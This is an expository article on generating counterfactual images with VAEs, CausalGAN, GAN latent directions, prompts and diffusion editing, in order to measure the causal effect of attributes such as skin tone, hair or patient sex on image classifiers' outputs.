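# Counterfactual images from generative models, and whether classifiers treat them like real ones

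## What is being measured, and why ordinary test images cannot show it

An image classifier is a trained program that scores a picture for each category it knows, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on test images, but even high accuracy doesn't show which properties of the picture the score depends on. An X-ray classifier may depend on the direction from which the machine took the picture, and a classifier that guesses gender may depend on hair length. To find out, researchers make counterfactual images, which change one property of a picture and whatever that property causes, but keep everything else the same. They run the classifier on both versions and average the change in its score across many pictures. The altered pictures usually come from a generative model, a program that has learned from a large collection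 of images to produce new ones like them.

The classifier being audited, f, is already trained, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. An attribute, which some papers call a "concept", is a property of an image that a person can name, such as eyeglasses, skin tone or a car in the background. The auditor wants to know whether changing one attribute alone would change f's output.

### The trouble with collected photographs

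The obvious approach is to sort real test images by the attribute and compare the classifier's error rates across the groups. A well-known example uses the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from six parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. In 2017 its makers ran three commercial gender classifiers on it, found far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group, and conjectured that skin colour and gender were the cause.

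Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, trained two classifiers and saw the same pattern on the portraits. They then tested both on roughly 5,300 generated faces in which skin tone, hair length and gender varied separately. Skin tone had no consistent effect on these faces. Short hair raised the error rate for women, but hair length hardly mattered for men. The portraits could not have revealed this because they include almost no light-skinned women with short hair and very few men with long hair, so comparing them by skin tone also partly compares them by hair length. The generated faces may have had flaws, and results from two research models do not establish what went wrong in the commercial ones, but neither limitation removes the ambiguity in the portraits.

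*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) distinguishes differences in accuracy from causal effects. Collected photographs can support the claim that accuracy differs between male and female faces in a dataset, but showing that gender *affects* accuracy requires images in which an experimenter has changed one attribute at a time.

### From attributes to image to output

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the quantity of interest a name and a definition. They begin with how a picture comes about. The objects in front of the camera, the light, the angle and the camera's own processing together cause the pixels. The idea comes from earlier work on handwritten digits: a person intends to write a 7, the intention drives a movement of the hand, and the movement leaves an image, so in that sense the label causes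 the picture. In slightly simplified notation, with C for the attribute under study and A for all the others:

(C, A) = h(ε₁)

I = g(C, A, ε₂)

output = f(I)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random noise. The function h generates the attributes jointly, so cars and bicycles can be correlated, and g turns the attributes into an image I. This system is a structural causal model. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) define such a model as a set of background variables with a probability distribution, plus a function for each remaining variable that computes it from its causes.

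Attributes such as the presence of a car affect the classifier's output only through the image's pixels. An auditor can run the classifier f as often as she likes, but nobody can write down the process g that turns attributes into an ordinary photograph, because it would have to model streets, weather, lenses and people.

The model also distinguishes an attribute from a classifier's prediction of it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with age. A person's youth is one of the causes of a photograph, while the classifier's output "young" is an effect of the photograph and may be wrong. The paper also explains that the leftover noise has to be independent of the attributes, because otherwise setting an attribute would shift the noise too, and holding the noise fixed would give the wrong image.

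### Seeing a car, putting a car there, and changing one photograph

An intervention, written do(C = c), removes whatever rule would have determined C and puts the constant c in its place. Doing do(car = 1) amounts to putting a car into every scene, including those that would never have had one, without touching the causes of cars, such as the kind of street. This gives three things that are easy to confuse:

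- **Images observed with C = c.** These are the photographs that happen to contain a car. They also contain whatever tends to accompany cars.
- **Images under do(C = c).** This is the interventional distribution, the images that would arise if someone put a car into every scene.
- **The counterfactual version of one image.** This starts from a particular photograph, keeps its other attributes and its noise (apart from anything the car itself causes), and changes the car.

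In the causal literature these correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives everyday examples. A shopkeeper cannot tell from past sales figures alone what would happen if she doubled the price, because customers would respond to the change. A drug trial cannot show how the same treated patients would have fared without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one layer almost always leave questions at a higher layer open. More photographs of the same kind do not help answer those questions, which require an experiment or an assumption from outside the data about what causes what.

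Estimating an average effect requires only the middle layer. Averaging the differences between counterfactual pairs also gives this effect, if the pairs cover a representative sample of images. Each pair shows the effect on an individual image as well.

The word "counterfactual" also has another use in explainable AI, where a counterfactual explanation is usually an image that someone has altered until the classifier assigns it to another class, as in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026). An attribute audit instead starts with a chosen change to the image and measures its effect on the classifier's output.

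### The causal concept effect

For an attribute that is either present or absent, Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E denotes the mean. In words, it is the classifier's average output if every scene had the attribute, minus its average output if none did. Statisticians know it as the average treatment effect. With a probability as output it lies between −1 and 1, and a classifier with several categories has one such number for each.

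CaCE is an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. If eyeglasses raise the score for half of all faces and lower it equally for the other half, CaCE is zero even though the classifier depends on eyeglasses for every face. CaCE also depends on g, the process that produces the images. A classifier may respond differently to one fixed cut-out of a car pasted into each scene than to real cars parked there, which is why the original definition includes g as a subscript.

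An attribute with more than two values, such as hair colour, needs a pair of values a and b:

CaCE(C, f, a, b) = E[f(I) | do(C = a)] − E[f(I) | do(C = b)]

To get a single number, one can fix b as the baseline and average over all the other values. Goyal and colleagues write the factor 1/N in front of this sum, but with N values the sum has only N − 1 terms. Dividing by N − 1 gives a proper average and guarantees exactly zero for a classifier that ignores the attribute.

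### When an attribute does not move alone

All this assumes that someone could set C without changing any other attribute. That is impossible when attributes exclude each other. If "blond" and "black-haired" are separate yes-or-no attributes, setting "blond" to 1 in a picture of a black-haired person describes hair that is both blond and black, which hair of a uniform colour cannot be. Treating hair colour as one attribute with several values solves this problem.

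The effect of an attribute is harder to measure when it causes other attributes. In the face model of Bjøru and colleagues, make-up influences whether the eyebrows look arched and the nose pointed. They took young women without make-up whom a classifier had rated unattractive, and computed the probability that adding make-up would flip the rating. The probability was 0.410 when they included make-up's effects on other attributes and 0.353 when they treated make-up as independent. These are probabilities of a flipped decision, not CaCE values, but CaCE also requires choosing whether to include such effects. For turning young faces old, where age also brings grey hair and glasses, the probabilities with and without these effects were 0.972 and 0.966 across the group, but 0.121 and 0 for one woman's photograph.

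Both versions are legitimate quantities. One is the effect of make-up including everything it causes, and the other is the effect of make-up with eyebrows and nose held fixed. The standard do-operator gives the first, since intervening on an attribute also changes whatever that attribute causes. The equations of Goyal and colleagues give the second, because they overwrite one attribute after sampling all of them. An auditor has to decide which to measure before generating any images.

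The generator must then match that decision. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) reports a test on handwritten digits. The researchers had chosen the causal graph themselves, so they knew which properties should change. Models that held every other attribute fixed kept too much constant, while models that used the correlations without their causal direction changed too much.

### A bicycle classifier that ignores cars

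Suppose that, whether or not a scene contains a car, a classifier outputs 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there is not. Bicycles appear in 90% of the images with cars and in 10% of the images without. Among images with cars, the mean output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Among images without cars, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The observed difference is 0.64, which looks like heavy reliance on cars.

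Adding a car to every scene, or removing every car, leaves the bicycles unchanged. If half of the original images contain cars, then half contain bicycles, and the classifier's mean output is 0.50 in both cases.

| | With a car | Without a car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, as observed | 90% | 10% | |
| Mean output, as observed | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Bicycles, under intervention | 50% | 50% | |
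| Mean output, under intervention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but Goyal and colleagues use the same case to motivate their measure, and under the half-and-half assumption the correlation between cars and bicycles is exactly the 0.8 they suppose. The observed difference can also miss a real effect. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for a bicycle alone, 0.5 for a bicycle next to a car, 0.4 for an empty street and 0 for a car alone. Adding a car always lowers its output by 0.4. Yet on the same photographs its mean output is 0.45 both with and without cars, so the observed difference is zero.

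*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) restates the general formula behind the example. With Y for the output:

observed: P(A, Y | C = c) = P(A | C = c) × P(Y | A, C = c)

intervened: P(A, Y | do(C = c)) = P(A) × P(Y | A, C = c)

Only the weights on the other attributes differ. This suggests a remedy that needs no new images. We can compare images with and without cars separately among those with bicycles and those without, then average the two results, weighting each by its group's share of all images. This works perfectly in the bicycle example because bicycles are the only attribute correlated with cars, and they are labelled. In general, A must include every common cause that confounds the comparison and no consequence of C.

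Goyal and colleagues do not trust adjusting for confounders in natural photographs, because nobody can list them all. Adjusting for the pixels themselves does not work either, since the pixels are a consequence of the attribute. Some combinations of attributes also barely occur. If a dataset has almost no light-skinned women with short hair, reweighting it cannot recover how the classifier responds to them.

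### Why a generator, and how it can mislead

The remaining option is to make the images. A photographer could do this for a few attributes, for example by towing a car away and shooting the scene again. But she could not change most attributes, such as the skin tone of a face or the sex of a patient, while keeping everything else the same. Editing by hand is also limited. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which researchers recoloured the skin in real portraits and found that extending the method to attributes such as hair length would be too onerous. Auditors therefore use a generator, which is a learned model or hand-written procedure that produces images with the attribute set to a chosen value.

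A learned generator can produce the wrong images because its training photographs contain the same correlations that spoiled the direct comparison, and it learns them. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, show this with digits on coloured backgrounds, where a hidden factor influences both digit and colour. They trained three standard kinds of generator on these images. When given a digit to draw, each one reproduced the observed colour bias instead of the mix of colours that would arise from setting the digit. In such a case, every image may look flawless even though the collection as a whole is wrong. In the bicycle example, a generator of this sort would add bicycles whenever it added cars, and the auditor would get 0.64 again.

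A fourth model, designed for causal questions, came closer, but Chen and colleagues point out that its answer was only one of a range that fit the training data equally well. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) concedes that the assumptions behind such images are strong and probably fail in real data, but defends the images as practically useful because they can still reveal a diagnostic model's reliance on a shortcut.

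The other danger is that the classifier reacts to flaws introduced by the generator. A faint texture or blur that a person overlooks may still change the score. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces that human raters judged likely to be fake for this reason, but that removes only the flaws people can see. Bjøru and colleagues found that turning one man's hair grey was enough for the classifier to call him old, and they acknowledge that the poor quality of the generated grey-haired faces may have contributed. An auditor cannot tell from the score alone how much of such a change came from grey hair and how much from bad rendering. Both problems contribute to the response gap, the difference between the classifier's mean output on generated images and its mean output on true images under the same intervention.

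## Generating new images with one attribute set

Some generators create new images from random noise rather than from a photograph, with the attribute set to a chosen value. Researchers can estimate the attribute's average effect by comparing a classifier's scores on two batches of these images, one with the attribute and one without, but they cannot learn from this how the classifier would score an altered version of a particular photograph.

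Four kinds of generator can create a new image with one attribute set to a chosen value: conditional variational autoencoders, causal generative adversarial networks, generators steered along a direction in their latent space, and text-to-image models. They set the attribute in different ways, but all learn from photographs in which attributes are correlated.

### Why asking for a bicycle brings a car

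Suppose a training set has 1,000 street scenes, and 500 of them contain a bicycle. Cars appear in 475 of the scenes with bicycles and 125 of those without. A developer trains a generator on these scenes with a single label, bicycle or no bicycle. If the generator learns the training data perfectly, 95% of the scenes it generates with bicycles will contain a car, compared with 25% of those it generates without bicycles.

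Suppose a classifier ignores bicycles and outputs 0.9 when there is a car and 0.1 when there is not. Its mean output is 0.86 on the generated bicycle scenes and 0.30 on the rest. The auditor would report an effect of 0.56 for bicycles, although the true effect is zero.

This happens because the generator has learned which images people *observe* with a bicycle. As before, observed images weight the other attributes A, here just cars, by p(A | C = c), whereas an intervention weights them by p(A):

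p(I | do(C = c)) = Σₐ p(I | C = c, A = a) × p(A = a)

The generator therefore needs labels for A as well as C. The auditor draws a value of A at its frequency in the whole population, regardless of C, then generates an image with that A and the chosen C. In the example, 60% of the images in both batches now contain cars. The classifier's mean output is 0.58 for both, so the false effect disappears.

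Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025), in *DoubleGen*, list three conditions for this formula to hold:

- **No unmeasured confounders.** A includes enough attributes to account for everything that influences both C and the rest of the image.
- **Consistency.** An image that happens to have C = c looks as it would have looked if someone had set C to c.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of other attributes in the population sometimes occurs together with C = c.

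A must also leave out any consequences of C that the auditor wants to count.

Even when positivity holds, an estimate can be unreliable if some combinations of attributes are rare in the training data. Only 25 of the 1,000 training scenes show a bicycle without a car, yet such scenes make up 40% of the images under do(bicycle = 1). The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the generator learned from those 25 scenes.

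Luedtke and Fukumizu show the same problem in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling and lipstick. They asked what the portraits would look like if everyone smiled. Of the smiling faces, 65% are labelled female and 56% wear lipstick, compared with 58% and 47% of all faces. A generator trained only on smiling faces therefore produces too many women and too many faces with lipstick.

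Their remedy adds two auxiliary models to the training. One estimates how likely a person with given attributes is to smile, so that training can give more weight to smiling faces from groups that rarely smile. The other generates smiling faces for any given set of attributes. The combined method removes the confounding if either model is right. In their test, the corrected generator covered more of the variety it should have produced than the ordinary one did (a recall of 0.74 against 0.65), but slightly fewer of its faces resembled real ones (a precision of 0.35 against 0.38). Nobody has portraits of every celebrity smiling, however, so even this comparison cannot check the generated faces against the true answer.

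*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) proposes a related correction and also assumes that the observed attributes account for all the bias. When a hidden factor influences both the attribute and the image, more labels of the same kind will not help. To address this, Chen and colleagues generate a family of models that all fit the data but differ in how strongly the hidden factor acts. An auditor using these models would get a range of effects instead of a single number.

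### Conditional variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an image. In a conditional VAE, both networks also receive labels. Goyal and colleagues supply the attribute C and the class label L, which is the category that the audited classifier is supposed to predict. Training a standard conditional VAE maximises

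E[log p(I | z, C, L)] − KL(q(z | I, C, L) ‖ p(z))

averaged over the training images. Here q is the encoder's distribution over z for a given image, and p(z) is a fixed noise distribution, usually a Gaussian. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a measure of the distance between two distributions, penalises the encoder for straying from the noise distribution. It allows the developer to discard the encoder after training, draw z at random, and still get plausible images from the decoder.

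Goyal and colleagues impose the intervention by drawing one z and decoding it twice with the same class label, once with C = 1 and once with C = 0. They run the classifier on both images and average the difference in its outputs over many draws of z. This gives the effect within one class. Averaging these effects across classes, weighted by each class's frequency in the population, gives an overall effect.

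The method works if z holds everything about the image except C and L. The training objective encourages this because it penalizes information stored in z but not information supplied by the labels. But this penalty also causes confounding. If bicycles nearly always appear with cars and only bicycles have a label, the decoder can get most of its information about cars from the bicycle label. Changing that label may then add or remove cars too, even though z stays the same. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect their VAE to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

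In their face experiment, the classifier predicts gender and the attribute is blond hair. The decoder receives labels for both, so it can change hair colour while holding gender constant. It receives no label for make-up or age, and nothing in the objective prevents these from changing with the hair. They also train the VAE on the classifier's own training data, so any combination that is rare in that data is rare for both models. VAE images are often blurred because, when z leaves a detail uncertain, an average of the possibilities gives a low reconstruction error.

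### CausalGAN: labels first, then the image

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) added a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each attribute to the attributes it causes.

They first train a network that produces only labels, in causal order. Each label has its own small network, which takes as input the labels that cause it and fresh noise. In their graph for CelebA, an arrow runs from "male" to "moustache", so the network computes "male" first and passes the result to the moustache network. They then train an image generator that produces a face from the full set of labels and more noise.

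The image generator is trained with two other networks besides the discriminator. A "Labeler" learns from real images to recognise attributes, and the generator is rewarded when the Labeler finds the requested attributes in its images. The Labeler alone would reward the generator for producing the same easily recognised face whenever the eyeglasses label is 1. An "Anti-Labeler" therefore learns from the generated images, and early in training the generator is penalised when their labels are too easy to guess. An audit needs the resulting variety because an average over a few typical faces is a poor guide to a population.

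To intervene on moustaches, one cuts the arrow into "moustache" in the causal graph and replaces the moustache network's output with 1. Labels earlier in the order don't change, so 42% of the faces are still male, as in the whole dataset, whereas sampling faces that have a moustache gives only men. In the same graph, smiling causes an open mouth. Among faces with open mouths, 76% are smiling, but opening everyone's mouth leaves the share of smiles at 48%. Labels later in the order can change. After "male" is set to 0, the moustache network receives the new value and produces almost no moustaches.

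The approach relies on the mathematical fact that if two models have the same correct graph and fit the observed data equally well, they also agree about every intervention. But the graph has to come from outside the data, and a test by Kocaoglu and colleagues shows that the data can do little to check it. They trained the label network with a completed version of their graph, in which every pair of attributes has an arrow, and again with all of those arrows reversed. Both versions matched the observed labels almost perfectly after training. But if moustaches caused maleness, setting "moustache" to 1 would produce only men, the same result as selecting faces with moustaches without intervening.

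*Causal Adversarial Network for Learning Conditional and Interventional Distributions* (2020) proposes a model that learns the causal graph from the data. The auditor doesn't have to draw the graph in advance, but still has to make assumptions about what causes what.

CausalGAN also assumes that no hidden factor influences two labels at once, and that every combination of labels can occur. CelebA violates the second assumption because it has no women labelled as having moustaches. The generator could still produce such images, as long as Kocaoglu and colleagues did not train it for too long. It combined what it had learned about women with what it had learned about moustaches on men. The results may be good guesses, but the training set had no labelled examples of women with moustaches to correct any mistakes.

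### Directions in a GAN's latent space

An ordinary GAN needs no attribute labels. Its generator G maps a random latent vector z to an image, and similar vectors usually give similar images. Researchers can often find a direction d in the latent space that mainly changes one attribute. For example, G(z) and G(z + d) might show nearly the same face with and without make-up.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used such directions to audit a classifier that detects smiles. They trained a GAN on CelebA, plus an encoder that estimates which z would produce a given face. For each attribute they encoded 800 faces that had it and 800 that did not, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups on 80% of them. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, scaled to length 1, is d. They then measured

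S = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

over random z. The classifier's output changed along several directions, including those for youth and make-up, even on faces whose mouths looked nearly the same.

S is similar to CaCE but not equal to it, because adding d moves every face by the same distance. A face that already has heavy make-up gets more, and a longer d gives a larger S. To estimate CaCE, an auditor would have to move each face just far enough to change the attribute from absent to present.

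The auditor draws z without regard to the attribute, so the other attributes appear about as often as in the training set. No further averaging would be necessary if d changed only its own attribute, but d often changes others. Denton and colleagues balanced smiling and gender labels between the two groups when fitting each direction, but the make-up direction still sometimes changed hair length or added or removed beards.

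Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, remove the overlap with a projection. If n₁ is the direction for eyeglasses and n₂ the direction for gender, both of length 1, the new direction is

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

The term n₁ᵀn₂ measures how much the eyeglasses direction points along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that part. With n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and n₂ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 0.8), which has no gender component. For several other attributes, one subtracts the part of n₁ that lies in the space their directions span. Balakrishnan and colleagues also made their directions perpendicular when generating the faces for their benchmark.

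In *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) measured how much overlap remains and tried a different remedy. They fitted the direction on 1,000 generated faces, chosen so that every combination of eyeglasses, gender, smiling and age was about equally common. The table gives the average change in an attribute predictor's scores after a step in the eyeglasses direction, for one GAN trained on celebrity faces.

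| Eyeglasses direction | Eyeglasses | Male | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.39 | +0.34 | −0.29 |
| After projection | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fitted on balanced faces | +0.32 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

The original direction made faces more male almost as much as it added eyeglasses, because most of the generated faces with eyeglasses were old men. An audit using that direction would have attributed much of the effect of gender and age to eyeglasses. Both remedies removed most of the problem but not all of it. The projection would be exact only if each attribute's score rose linearly along its direction. Balancing requires enough faces with every combination of attributes. Because the GAN reproduces the imbalance of its training set, Doubinsky and colleagues generated a million images to choose from. A second GAN, trained on a larger and less correlated collection, had less overlap to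 begin with.

Removing the overlap between two attribute directions isn't always right. When Denton and colleagues changed age, the hair often greyed or thinned, and they considered this appropriate. An auditor cannot determine from the geometry whether two directions overlap because one attribute causes the other or because both are common in the same people. Denton and colleagues warn that their latent space contains no model of causation.

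### Prompts that differ in one phrase

Text-to-image models require the least preparation. Most current ones are diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that gradually turns training images into noise. During training the model receives each image's caption, so a written prompt can then guide it from random noise to a picture. An auditor writes two prompts, such as "a street with a bicycle" and "a street with a bicycle and a car", generates many images from each, and compares the classifier's mean outputs for the two sets. Starting both prompts from the same noise often makes the two images more alike, but it does not guarantee that only the car differs.

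The prompt represents C and A in the formula above. It mentions only a few of the things in a picture, and the model fills in the rest with whatever usually accompanies those words in its training data. If the prompt is "a street with a bicycle", the training data determines how often cars appear. Writing "a bicycle and no cars" in some prompts and "a bicycle and several cars" in others makes cars part of A. The auditor should then mix these prompts in the proportions found in the population she is auditing, since the model's training images may come from a very different one.

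*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that controlling generation with text alone often relies on biases in the training data, and that even minor edits can cause unrelated changes. It attributes this to the lack of information in a prompt about what causes what. A newer model may draw the requested objects more faithfully, but this does not determine what should happen to the attributes the prompt leaves out.

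An auditor who changes one attribute in a prompt can at least check whether others changed too. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a procedure for measuring bias in text-to-image models. It creates variants of a prompt that differ along one axis, such as gender, and generates images from each. A visual question-answering model then assigns each image a value on every axis. The answers can reveal, for example, that changing the gender in the prompt also changes people's apparent age. Someone auditing a classifier could use the same procedure to find which other attributes changed along with the one she set, as long as she asks about them and the question-answering model answers correctly.

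### Choosing between them

| | Control | Realism | Labels needed | Rare combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | Sets labelled attributes directly; unlabelled ones may follow | Often blurred | The attribute and class of every training image | Few examples to learn from |
| CausalGAN | Sets the attribute and lets its labelled consequences follow | Depends on the image generator | Every attribute in the graph, plus the graph | Can request any; unseen ones are guesses |
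| Latent direction | Adjusts strength smoothly; correlated attributes may move too | High for faces | None for the GAN; labelled images or an attribute predictor to fit the direction | Can push a common face towards a rare one, if the direction is clean |
| Paired prompts | Fixes only what the words specify | High | None beyond the captions used in training | Easy to request; the auditor must check that they appear |

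For an auditor who knows which attributes cause which, CausalGAN's method of sampling labels before generating an image is more useful than its 2017 image generator. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that their label network can be combined with any image generator that reproduces the correct distribution of images for each set of labels. The auditor could use a current diffusion model instead. The sampled labels could be written into prompts, although a text-to-image model trained on other photographs would reproduce that distribution only approximately. The label network would then set how often cars and bicycles occur together and the image generator would draw them, two tasks that a single generator tends to mix up.

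When the auditor doesn't know the causal graph, a latent direction or a pair of prompts is an easy way to find attributes worth investigating. But an effect found this way may come from something else that changed along with the attribute, such as a beard that disappeared when make-up was added.

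## Changing one attribute in an existing image

Suppose a classifier detects fluid around the lungs, and an auditor wants to know whether its score depends on the patient's sex. She has a chest X-ray of a 60-year-old woman and needs to see how it would look if the patient were a man. A generator that starts from random noise would produce an X-ray of an unrelated man, so she needs a method that keeps everything in the original X-ray that does not depend on sex.

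### Abduction, action and prediction

The usual method comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the hidden noise that, together with the patient's attributes, would have produced this X-ray.
2. **Action:** intervene to set sex to male.
3. **Prediction:** with the same noise, recompute everything that sex influences, including the image.

The causal graph determines which attributes change in the third step. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) assumes a simple graph for MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Age, sex, race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) all influence the image, and age also influences effusion. Changing sex in this graph changes only the image, so the male version must show a patient of the same age and race, still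 without fluid. If the auditor changed age instead, she would also have to recompute effusion.

In *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed graph for PadChest, another X-ray collection. In their graph, sex and age influence the areas of the heart and of each lung, so these three areas must change with sex.

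An example with invented numbers shows what abduction adds. Suppose heart area equals the average for the patient's sex and age plus individual noise. The average at 60 is 100 units for women and 115 for men, and this woman's heart measures 108. Abduction gives a noise value of +8, and prediction adds this to the male average, so the male version has a heart of 123. Using 115 would discard the fact that her heart is large for a woman her age, and leaving it at 108 would make it smaller than the male average.

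The image needs the same treatment, but its noise has to record thousands of details, such as the tilt of the patient's shoulders, an old fracture and the machine's contrast setting. The methods below differ mainly in how they store these details.

### Storing the details in latent noise

Pawlowski, Coelho de Castro and Glocker introduced deep structural causal models in 2020. These models use a neural network for each function in the causal model. For attributes such as age or heart area, they use normalizing flows, which are networks that can run in both directions, so the noise behind an observed value can be computed exactly. For the image they use a conditional VAE. Its decoder takes the latent vector z and the attributes, which we can write as pa, and returns a mean μ and a spread σ for each pixel:

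pixel = μ(z, pa) + σ(z, pa) × ε

The image's noise therefore has two parts, z and ε. The encoder estimates z from the X-ray and its attributes, and ε is the difference between a pixel's actual brightness and the decoder's mean μ, divided by the standard deviation σ. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.62 and the decoder gives μ = 0.60 and σ = 0.04. Then ε is (0.62 − 0.60) / 0.04 = 0.5. If the decoder gives μ = 0.50 and σ = 0.04 for the same z with sex set to male, the new pixel is 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.52.

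If the attributes and z stay the same, the formula returns exactly 0.62, so a null edit looks perfect even when the decoder is poor. If the decoder fails to reproduce some visible sign of sex, ε will contain it and carry it into the male version.

Pawlowski and colleagues worked with low-resolution images. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the VAE with a hierarchical one (HVAE), which has many layers of latent variables and can produce sharper images. Modern HVAEs usually learn the distribution of these latents from data. If that distribution depended on sex, the latents would no longer be the independent noise that abduction needs. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose two designs. The first avoids this problem by keeping the latents' distribution independent of the attributes and feeding the attributes in separately at each layer. The second lets the latents depend on the attributes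 and recomputes the latents after the intervention, so it can separate an attribute's direct effect on the image from the effect that passes through the latents.

They tested both designs on handwritten digits produced by a known causal process. After they changed the digit, a separate classifier recognised the intended digit in 99.5% of the images from the first design. The figure for the 2020 model was 83.2%, or 97.9% with a different training setting.

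On real X-rays, the HVAE often failed to make the requested change. The latents for a woman's X-ray can already encode her sex, and ordinary training doesn't force the decoder to use the new label instead. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a second round of training. They changed attributes at random, ran attribute predictors on the edited images, and adjusted the HVAE until the predictors could detect the requested values. They also constrained the HVAE to fit real images at least as well as before.

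They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random image with an attribute above a random image without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. When they edited race, the AUROC for race rose from about 0.58 before the second round to 0.87 after it. For edits to effusion, it rose from about 0.72 to 0.98.

But the AUROC for race also rose when they edited only sex, from about 0.75 to 0.84. Part of this may be a genuine improvement, if the first round had blurred the signs of race. It may also mean that the edited X-rays exaggerate them. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, attribute such amplification in HVAEs to the training with predictors. (Training against the audited classifier itself would be worse still, since the generator would learn whatever moves its score.)

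### Running a diffusion model backwards

Most newer editors use diffusion models. After t steps of adding noise to an image x₀, the mixture is

x_t = √α_t × x₀ + √(1 − α_t) × noise

where α_t falls from 1 to almost 0. A network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture, the step number and the attributes. If n is its estimate, one can work out what the clean image would be, and then mix it again with slightly less noise:

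x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) × n) / √α_t

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} × x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) × n

Repeating this step produces an image. The process adds no new randomness, so it can also run in reverse, mixing in slightly more noise at each step. An auditor starts with the woman's X-ray, runs the model towards noise with sex set to female, and then runs it back to an image with sex set to male. The noise pattern reached in between takes the place of z and ε. If the noise estimator were perfect, keeping sex set to female in both directions would restore the original X-ray.

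The noise pattern preserves the layout of a picture fairly well, but the model revises the image at every denoising step, and a person's identity can drift. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* adds a second code to prevent this. An encoder summarises the original image in a vector, which stays the same throughout generation. On celebrity faces, adding the code reduced LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, from 0.171 to 0.096 for edits to eyeglasses. The edits became slightly less reliable, with the attribute predictor's F1 score for eyeglasses falling from 99.1 to 96.9 out of 100. For smiles, LPIPS fell from 0.139 to 0.066 and F1 from 99.1 to 94.9.

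An identity code does not specify which attributes belong together. In preliminary experiments, changing the smiling attribute sometimes also removed a person's hair or glasses. The researchers reduced this by giving the model four more labels (male, lipstick, bald and hat) and holding them fixed.

A model can also preserve the original by hardly editing it. In their test on digits, an earlier diffusion method restored the original most closely when they reversed the edit, but it had produced the requested digit only 17% of the time.

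### Guidance and its side effects

Diffusion models also tend to ignore requested attributes, and the usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer sometimes replaces the attributes with a blank, so that the network can estimate the noise with or without them. At each step of generation, the guided estimate is

n(blank) + ω × [n(attributes) − n(blank)]

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary estimate. A larger ω exaggerates the difference that the attributes make. In terms of probability, guidance favours images in proportion to

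p(x) × p(attributes | x)^ω

where p(attributes | x) is the probability that an image x has the requested attributes.

These attributes include all the labels, even those the auditor did not change. Suppose the model could produce two male versions of the X-ray that differ only in how clearly they show the patient's race. The probability of her recorded race is 0.9 given the first image and 0.6 given the second. This favours the first image by a factor of 1.5 at ω = 1, and by 1.5³, or about 3.4, at ω = 3. Guidance therefore pushes the model towards stronger signs of race, although the auditor changed only the patient's sex.

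Xia and colleagues saw the same thing on celebrity faces. With strong guidance, making one person smile also made her look older and gave her glasses. Their remedy, factored guidance, sorts the attributes into two groups and gives each its own weight:

p(x) × p(changed attributes | x)^ω₁ × p(unchanged attributes | x)^ω₂

The first group contains the edited attribute and everything it causes. For the X-ray, this group includes sex, and would include heart area if the graph did. Race and effusion belong in the second group. Keeping ω₂ at 1 leaves the factor in the example at 1.5, however large ω₁ becomes. This requires no retraining. At each step, the network makes one estimate with all attributes blank and one for each group with the other group blank.

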